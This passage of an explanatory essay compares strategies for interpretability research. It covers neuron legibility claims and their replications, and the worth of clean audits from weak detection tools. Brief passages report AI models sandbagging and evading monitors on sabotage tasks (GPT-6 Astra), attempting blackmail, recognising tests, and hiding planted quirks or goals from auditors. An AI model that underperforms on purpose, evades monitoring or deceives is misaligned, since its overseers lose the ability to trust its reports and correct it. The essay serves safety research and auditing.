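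The essay summarises these failures without giving their size, but the MIB benchmark had independently found that SAE features were no better than single neurons for locating a known concept. DeepMind's team still considers SAEs powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for, but when researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends building a dataset for that purpose. It therefore gave SAE research a lower priority. Geiger had reached a similar view because he objected to the way SAEs learn.

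### Real models and objective tests

The new strategy, like the scaling-now approach, favours studying behaviour that arises by itself in capable models. The team does not recommend open-ended exploration of toy models, GPT-2 small or artificial model organisms, because a researcher can easily end up studying quirks that do not generalise. It accepts projects on these models but wants a more convincing reason for each.

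It adopts the validation-first strategy's objective tests, comparisons with simple methods, and attempts to disprove one's own hypothesis. It also values model organisms when a task needs a known answer, as in the auditing game with a hidden goal. The team no longer thinks that white-box methods are inherently more rigorous than black-box ones. It wants findings to be demonstrated in terms that don't depend on interpretability concepts. On this view, showing that a vector made from test-related prompts changes how often a model attempts blackmail is stronger evidence than showing that a feature appears to represent recognition of tests.

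### Can a good score mislead?

A measure tends to become less informative when people optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. In the essay's example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss any model that deceives strategically. The team proposes to keep asking how the task could diverge from the real goal, test on different data, and replace the task when it no longer serves that goal. This helps less with a model that conceals something in a way researchers have not thought of than with failures they can imagine.

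Some outcomes are also unsuitable as targets. Jack Lindsey's team tried to steer Sonnet 4.5 so that it would not recognise tests, to see how it then behaved. If the team had chosen steering vectors by how much misbehaviour they produced, it could have found vectors that simply cause misbehaviour. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a finished result but not particularly helpful during the research. DeepMind's researchers accept this for his team, which has early access to new models and, in their view, unusually good judgement about what to pursue, but they do not expect it to apply to most of their readers.

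Another objection is that focusing on tasks will displace the search for understanding. A commenter on the essay argues that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to do so. The team concedes that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. But it expects such work to be overrepresented because researchers enjoy it, and recommends checking after about two weeks whether an exploration has led to anything testable. It admits it can't easily tell whether too many people are working on reverse-engineering, so its advice about what the next researcher should work on rests on an impression.

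A method that succeeds on a proxy may also fail on the models that matter. The team replies that the first truly dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models, but no present-day task can confirm that forecast. A method can also have a good success rate even if the explanation behind it is wrong, as the research on fact editing had suggested. Predictions like the one about backtracking are better evidence that an explanation is right.

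### The claim that neurons are already readable

The next dispute arose from many months of largely exploratory research. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in large models are understandable as they are, rejecting a view he had helped to establish. He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at Goodfire, the company that had collected activations from a trillion-parameter model.

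That view begins with neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with too few neurons for its concepts stores unrelated ones in the same neurons because they rarely interfere with each other. If that explanation is right, researchers must untangle the concepts before they can study them, and SAEs are one way to try. If Cammarata is right, they can study the original network and avoid the errors that a stand-in introduces.

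Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken it as evidence of arbitrary mixing. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, it also reacts to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes a revision of 30 October in which he clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

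He also changed InceptionV1's architecture without changing its size or training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100%. He concludes that the original's later layers had learned badly. To explain the mixtures that remain in other models, he proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to additional, related patterns during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

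### What the 90% figure counts

The most quoted number in the essay comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. To understand it, one needs to know what a neuron adds to the model's running list of numbers:

contribution = a × w

Here a is the neuron's activation on the current token, and w is a list of numbers fixed in training. In many recent models a can be positive or negative, so the same neuron can add w or subtract it. Each sign is called a "pole". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

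The audit counts poles, so a neuron that responds to French cooking when positive and to tax law when negative would count as two clean poles. The share of neurons with a single meaning could therefore be lower than 90%. The figure also depends on which activations are included. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so including weak activations makes it look less specific. Some of its seemingly unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the analysis tool missed because it looked only at earlier words. Cammarata warns against relying on the exact percentage and says he kept a number in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without one.

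A person who keeps looking for a common theme will often find one, even in an arbitrary collection, so the audit needs a null test. Researchers could mix the strongest examples from two randomly chosen neurons, present them as coming from one, and count how often the same procedure finds a single job. A rate of 90% for real neurons would be much less impressive if the rate for these artificial neurons were 50% rather than 2%.

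Some of Cammarata's cases are easier to check than the V shape. The newsletter thezvi quotes his account of a neuron in a frontier language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to web addresses in an encoded form that looks like random letters. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words. Anyone can check this common theme by repeating the decoding, without relying on imagination.

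### Why 1.7% and 90% do not belong on one scale

In 2023, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Press reports cited this alongside the 90% figure, making it look as though understanding had increased about fiftyfold. thezvi objects that the two figures are not directly comparable.

The earlier study measured how well automatically written explanations fitted neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model than Qwen3-32B. The new audit examines how many main jobs each pole in Qwen3-32B has. A neuron could pass the new test and fail the old one if it is clearly "about" legal disputes but nobody can write a description precise enough to predict which legal sentences activate it.

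Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a comparison that removes one of these differences. Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons, and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. Deciding what counts as one meaning introduces more uncertainty, which a bigger sample would not reduce. To measure progress since 2023, someone would need to write new descriptions for the same neurons and score them by the old method.

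### Objections from other researchers

Some people at OpenAI greeted the essay as a historic advance, but many interpretability researchers reacted more calmly. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look to him like mixtures of meanings.

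Nanda's other objection would apply even if every label were right, because meaning can lie in a combination of neurons or representations. Hindustan Times gives the deliberately absurd example of a neuron for pointed objects that could form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and a frontier model has far more.

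*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports two harsher verdicts. Chris Potts, who had defended the field against general scepticism in 2025, regards the essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% do not necessarily conflict, because a person could know what nearly every part of a machine mainly does and still understand very little of what the parts do together.

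### The technical paper and a partial check

The technical companion appeared on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it does not directly test the figure for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts, whereas a dense model uses the same neurons for every token.

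The paper tests neurons more strictly than the essay did. The team kept only the strongest activations in each layer on each token and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. The team then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons do mix unrelated things.

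Research agents also wrote a description of each neuron. A model that saw only the description could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Even a vague description can pass this test, because "American states" would separate a Colorado neuron's examples from most random text almost as well as "Colorado" would. A more demanding test used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token, then put the simulated values back into the model. This reversed 73% of what the team estimated was the reversible damage from ablating the neuron, which is causal evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses.

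Both results mainly concern strong activations. A small average rise in loss does not show that weak activations are unimportant for rare behaviour, which is often what matters in a safety audit. DeepMind's team had suggested that networks combine some legible structure with a long tail of messy rules of thumb. The Goodfire results are equally consistent with that picture and with a network that is clean throughout. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that results on familiar text are an incomplete test of interpretability, because it is supposed to help people anticipate problems in new situations.

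Outsiders have begun to check the work. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) reports a test of the first result on 23 open models. The test allowed loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also grew with model size in the three other families of dense models. An explanation that mentions 286,000 neurons for one token is hard to use, even if each neuron has a perfect label.

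The same test suggests that Goodfire's headline number was somewhat favourable. Goodfire had left the expert that processes every token untouched. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, compared with the 7.8% Goodfire reported for the other experts. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in Goodfire's model. It has announced a separate labelling study of the 90% claim, but as of late November nobody had published a replication of that claim.

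### A clear label and an unknown effect

A neuron's label usually describes what activates it rather than its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give an example from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron adds "John" to the output when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of what activates this neuron does not mention John, so someone searching the labels for neurons that affect the name would miss it.

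This neuron responds to both computer security and the Bible, but its output has one simple function. The number of clean neurons therefore depends on whether a researcher examines inputs or outputs. Shone and Dunlap, whose study Anthropic published, looked at outputs and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so the mechanism was readable, but a developer could not have learned what to change from any single label.

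If a neuron labelled "deception" is active while a model lies, it may be helping to produce the lie, or it may only register that the text contains one. To find out what a labelled neuron contributes to a behaviour, researchers still have to ablate it, compare the effect with that of ablating equally active neurons, and account for other components that may take over its role.

Shone and Dunlap's second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), compares neurons with other methods in the sort of practical test that DeepMind's team recommends. Neurons chosen without labelled examples generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned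 models. These results give developers a reason to try neurons when they have no labelled examples, but little reason to replace a good trained classifier.

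## The errors each strategy risks and what they cost

Researchers who trust an interpretability method too early may act on wrong results, and those who wait too long may have no results when a decision is due. Either mistake can lead a company to release a dangerous model. Barez and colleagues list the risks of using mechanistic interpretability for safety and estimate when each will matter. They consider false confidence a problem already, and expect that in the near term tools will also fail unnoticed in deployment. In the long term, they say, heavy spending on interpretability could delay behavioural safeguards. Their list covers the harm from using a method, but a comparison of the two strategies must also count the harm from lacking a method or rejecting one that works.

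### What can go wrong when scaling comes first

Researchers risk a false discovery, in which they credit part of a model with a role it does not play. Suppose ablating an attention head harms a behaviour, restoring the head undoes the harm, and a probe can read the relevant information from it. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that even this evidence does not establish the head's role without a matched intervention test. The behaviour may depend on the head only as a radio depends on its power cable, which does not select the station. The paper studied simple computations and a small model, so it cannot show how common the mistake is in frontier models.

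False reassurance is more dangerous because people respond to it by doing less. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that fine-tunes a model for safety and then examines the 1,000 SAE features most relevant to malicious behaviour. None of them contributes to deception, so the team concludes that the model has become safer. But a feature the team skipped because its label seemed harmless may contribute to deception. Examining another thousand would help little if the team still chose features by their labels.

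Scaling first can also commit a group to the wrong method. Google DeepMind's work on SAEs in 2024 is an example, though the group lost mostly researchers' time.

### What can go wrong when validation comes first

A field that relies on tests inherits their faults, and developers may tune methods to how a test is scored. Tests of calibration, which is how closely a tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right, are one example. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that a method can do well on a standard measure of calibration by always reporting the same number, close to its overall accuracy. An oracle that was right 40% of the time and always claimed 40% confidence would get an excellent score, but an auditor could not use its confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones.

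Bad tests can also lead researchers to reject a good method. In the calibration study, oracles had to name a model's secret word from its activations alone, and the test used 20 different words. On Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle was right 6% of the time when it read activations from halfway through the model and 41% of the time when it read them from three quarters of the way through. A benchmark that read only from the middle layer would have made a usable tool look almost worthless.

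The choice of test model can have the same effect. *Pando* (2026) varies whether its model organisms explain their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, prompting the model worked at least as well as every white-box method. A developer who tested only on such models might conclude that access to the internals adds nothing, although the tools are meant for models that do not explain themselves. A developer could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a white-box tool adds information when it has only helped the auditor draw out behaviour that better prompts would have revealed. *Pando* therefore gives the black-box method the same budget and the same record of questions and answers as the white-box methods.

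Finally, small test models may lack the behaviour that matters, such as the tendency to recognise tests that emerged in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Which errors come to light

| Error | Strategy that risks it more | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| False discovery | Scaling first | A failed replication, or a failed prediction that rival explanations do not share |
| False reassurance | Scaling first | Another check, or an incident after release |
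| Effort on a wrong method | Scaling first | A comparison with simpler methods |
| Tools that arrive too late | Validation first | The delay is obvious, but the problems that a tool would have caught may not be |
| Methods tuned to artificial tests | Validation first | Poor results on natural behaviour whose cause is known |
| Good methods rejected | Validation first | A new trial with other settings or test models |
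| Behaviour absent from small models | Validation first | Direct study of a large model |

People usually discover an error when something unexpected happens. False alarms are easy to find because someone investigates them. After a clean audit, nobody has a reason to look further, so false reassurance can last until the model causes harm. Rejecting a good method is also hard to notice as a mistake, because once people stop using the method, nobody sees what it would have found. Each strategy therefore risks at least one serious error that its ordinary practice will not correct.

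Orgad and colleagues describe a cycle in which the field does not reward practical results, methods go unvalidated, and deployment yields little feedback, even though more use should in principle produce more of it. If they are right, scaling first currently corrects fewer errors than its advocates expect, though building better feedback into deployment could change that.

### What a clean audit is worth

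A simplified example shows how much a company can learn from an unreliable tool. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real model's risk. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden problem and the tool raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. The example uses two detection rates, which are the average scores of activation oracles in the Model Organism Lottery: 41.1% on trained organisms and 16.3% on their distilled students.

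Treating these scores as detection rates is a simplification. Szablewski and colleagues measured how often an AI judge decided that an investigator had named a planted quirk, using the better of two layers. The models were small and the quirks harmless, and by default the oracles could compare each organism with a version without the quirk. A real audit would be harder in several of these respects.

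If p is the prior chance of a problem, s the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

chance of a problem after a clean audit = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

chance of a problem after an alarm = ps / [ps + (1 − p)f]

For 1,000 models, of which 100 have a problem, the results are approximately:

| | Detection rate 41.1% | Detection rate 16.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found | 41 | 16 |
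| Problems missed | 59 | 84 |
| False alarms | 45 | 45 |
| Chance of a problem after a clean audit | 6.4% | 8.9% |
| Chance of a problem after an alarm | 48% | 27% |

The alarms are much more informative than the clean results. Even the weaker tool's alarm raises the chance of a problem from 10% to 27%, which would justify a closer look, so the tool can be a good source of hypotheses. Its clean result provides almost no assurance, because it lowers the chance only to 8.9%. Eliminating false alarms would hardly help, since the chance after a clean result would still be about 8.5%. For a clean result to lower the chance to 1%, the tool would have to detect about 91% of problems.

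### When a weak tool does harm

So far, a clean result from the weaker tool looks nearly useless but not harmful. It becomes harmful if people respond by checking less carefully in other ways.

Suppose other checks, such as behavioural tests, catch a share q of all problems, and that they and the tool miss problems independently. A missed problem causes a loss L, and a false alarm causes a loss C. After a clean result from the tool, the other checks lose a share k of their power, perhaps because the company runs fewer tests or staff pay less attention. The value of k ranges from 0, where nothing changes, to 1, where the other checks catch nothing.

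The tool has one benefit and two costs:

- **Extra problems caught:** the tool finds a share s of the problems, but the other checks would have caught some of those anyway. The gain is p·s·(1 − q)·L.
- **False alarms:** these cost (1 − p)·f·C.
- **Problems missed through weaker checking:** the other checks would have caught a share q of the problems that the tool misses. They now catch only q(1 − k), so the additional loss is p·(1 − s)·q·k·L.

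Assuming that every correct alarm leads to a repair, and leaving out the expense of running the tool, using it pays only if

p·s·(1 − q)·L > (1 − p)·f·C + p·(1 − s)·q·k·L

Let q be one half, L be 100 and C be 1. For the better tool, this gives 2.055 > 0.045 + 2.945k, so k must be below about 0.68. For the weaker tool, it gives 0.815 > 0.045 + 4.185k, and k must be below about 0.18. Without any tool, the average cost is 5 per model. With a tool, it is:

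| | Other checks unchanged (k = 0) | Half their power lost (k = 0.5) | All their power lost (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate 41.1% | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| Detection rate 16.3% | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.4 |

The harm a weak tool does thus depends on how much a company relaxes its other checks after a clean result. If those checks lost a fifth of their power, the company would be worse off with the weaker tool than with none, even if every reading were reported honestly. The clean result would not justify relaxing them that much, because it lowers the chance of a problem by only about one percentage point.

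Good behavioural tests increase this danger. If the other checks caught 80% of problems instead of half, the limits on k would fall to about 0.16 and 0.04, because a clean result would displace more valuable checks. The limits also fall if the tool tends to find the same problems as the other checks. If it found only those, it would add no benefit, and relaxing the other checks at all would be a loss. Realistic training lowers the limit too. On the organisms whose quirk Szablewski and colleagues built into part of the original training, the oracles averaged 10.8%, which gives a limit of about 0.11.

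The value of k for a real safety team is unknown, but it is unlikely to be zero. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) cite cases in which clinicians abandoned their own correct judgement for an AI system's and lawyers submitted precedents that an AI system had invented. They warn that unreliable interpretation methods can likewise create a false sense of security. Researchers could measure this effect by giving two groups of auditors the same model organism, telling only one group that an interpretability tool had found nothing, and comparing how often each group found the planted problem.

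### The cost of waiting

Leading models now replace one another quickly. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 topped the organisation's capability index for roughly a year after March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The studies that exposed the faults of model organisms took about a year, long enough for several new models to take the lead.

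A validated method can still be useful after a new model takes the lead. The Decoder notes that each new leader now improves on the last by less than in GPT-4's time, and successive models may be similar enough inside for the same method to work. But some of the work must be repeated for each model. For the oracle calibration study, researchers had to train their own oracle for Qwen3.6-27B because none existed. The best place to read activations also varied, from a quarter of the way through Gemma-2-9B to three quarters of the way through Gemma-3-27B. Validation that takes a year is therefore of limited use unless researchers can quickly repeat its most important parts on each new model.

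Outsiders face a further delay because they can inspect only models with public weights. Epoch AI finds that the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. A year-long study may therefore delay outside validation more than the wait for a comparable open model does.

A stronger reason to hurry is that one of the other checks may be getting weaker. Companies monitor the reasoning that models write before they answer (the chain of thought). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. It also sometimes evades the company's internal monitors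 on sabotage tasks. OpenAI concludes that the field needs auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

These results mostly show what Astra can do when instructed to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides reasoning in a secret code within ordinary text, and overall it was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. The trend could still continue. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation between written words. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

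In the calculation, weaker monitoring means a lower q, which makes a white-box tool more valuable. If the other checks caught only 30% of problems, the weaker tool would be worth using as long as k was below about 0.44. The better tool would be worth using even if people skipped every other check after it gave a clean result.

Companies will also keep making release decisions while researchers validate their tools. Another paper titled *Position* argues that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims that governance now requires. Waiting for better white-box tools means relying on these tests.

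The same illustrative numbers give a rough estimate of the effect of delay. With q back at one half and k at 0, the weaker tool saves about 0.8 per model and the better one about 2. Over ten releases, using the weaker tool throughout saves 7.7. Waiting for the better tool saves more only if it is ready in time for at least four of them. If a release came every seven weeks, researchers would have about ten months to deliver it. This comparison favours validation only if the extra research produces a better tool. Amodei's argument from timing similarly depends on early tools that work.

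### Does haste multiply unchecked claims?

An advocate of validation can reply that hurrying will produce claims faster than anyone can test them. Larger models make this worse, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. When the evidence does not single out one explanation, the chance of finding a spurious one that fits grows with the number and complexity of the candidates. Automated research agents could add to the problem by producing more explanations.

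Brain imaging is a discouraging precedent. The dead salmon study exposed one statistical mistake in 2009, but in 2016 researchers were still finding that widely used procedures produced too many false positives. A 2020 study then showed that research groups given the same data and question reached different results. Separate tests of the methods revealed these errors, which years of routine use had not removed.

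But psychology and the social sciences had a similar crisis and reformed without suspending research. Researchers began to register their plans in advance, use larger samples and correct for multiple comparisons. Interpretability researchers have an advantage because they can rerun a network exactly and build comparison networks with little effort.

Claims can also go unchecked for reasons other than haste. Careful researchers contradicted one another about group operations in a small network, and the circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku would be just as hard to check if Anthropic had published them more slowly, because the model's weights are private. The objection is therefore a good reason to require checks alongside each claim and to give outsiders more access, but a weaker reason to keep the methods away from large models.

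### Plans that combine the two

Researchers could test a tool's reliability while a company uses it. Whenever the company applied the tool to a new frontier model, one team would investigate the model while another ran null tests and planted known problems in copies of it. The second team could quickly discover, for example, that the tool was reading the wrong layer. This plan suits the pace of releases because it validates the tool on each new model, but planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones.

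In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes judging explanations by whether they help experts catch errors and whether the resulting corrections work. A domain expert, such as a doctor, would ask why a model reached a conclusion and point out any mistake. An AI agent would then find the cause inside the model, correct it permanently and check for side effects. The proposal is a research agenda, and nobody has yet shown that the whole system works.

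One of its own examples illustrates the main weakness, which is that feedback from experts exposes only the mistakes they recognise. A patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight, and the model diagnoses a lung infection. The system reports that the model gave too little weight to the flight, which supposedly makes jet lag the more likely explanation. But breathlessness after a long flight can also be a sign of a blood clot in the lung, which is an emergency. A doctor who accepted the suggestion would introduce a new error into the model, and the system would record a successful correction. Expert feedback therefore offers little protection against a deception nobody suspects.

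Sanchez and Yu would instead grade each method on five levels of evidence. A method must first reflect the model's reasoning accurately and be relevant to the task. It must then withstand review by independent experts, give stable results, and work across dozens of varied tasks, including some with known answers. At the highest level, it must lead to a new prediction that a real-world experiment confirms. Their example of good practice is iterative random forests, a method for finding interactions between variables such as genes. In a study of heart disease, biologists reviewed its findings mixed with controls, some chosen at random, without knowing which were which.

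Auditors could adopt blind review with random controls immediately. The highest level is harder to apply to audits, because a laboratory can test a predicted gene interaction, but an auditor cannot safely wait to see whether a released model deceives people. The framework also grew out of work on iterative random forests, so their good grades under it are not independent evidence that it works.

Other proposals set the standard of evidence according to how a claim will be used. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that a leading machine-learning conference require each paper to include an inventory of its frontier AI safety claims. Authors who cannot publish their evidence could show it to reviewers in confidence, and for hazardous material the reviewers would usually be a panel of five to seven people. Authors who cannot share their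 evidence even in confidence could describe their experience, but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release. Under this rule, a company could report an unrepeatable white-box audit as a lead for other researchers, but could not use it to justify a release. The rule would apply only to papers submitted to the conference, and companies publish many of their safety claims elsewhere.

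A company could apply the same idea to its own decisions. Until it knew a tool's detection rate, it would let an alarm trigger more checks but would not let a clean result replace any, which sets k to 0. With the numbers used here, the tool would then be worth using even if it detected only about 1% of problems, or 9% if the loss from a false alarm were 10 instead of 1. These figures again leave out the expense of running the tool.

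People may struggle to follow such a rule, because those who know that an audit was clean may relax without meaning to. The company could withhold the result from its behavioural testers until they had finished. It would also have to accept that it could use the tool's results to stop a release but never to support one. To use a clean result as evidence of safety, the company would first have to measure how often the tool detects the kinds of problems it fears, which would take time whatever rule it had for handling results.
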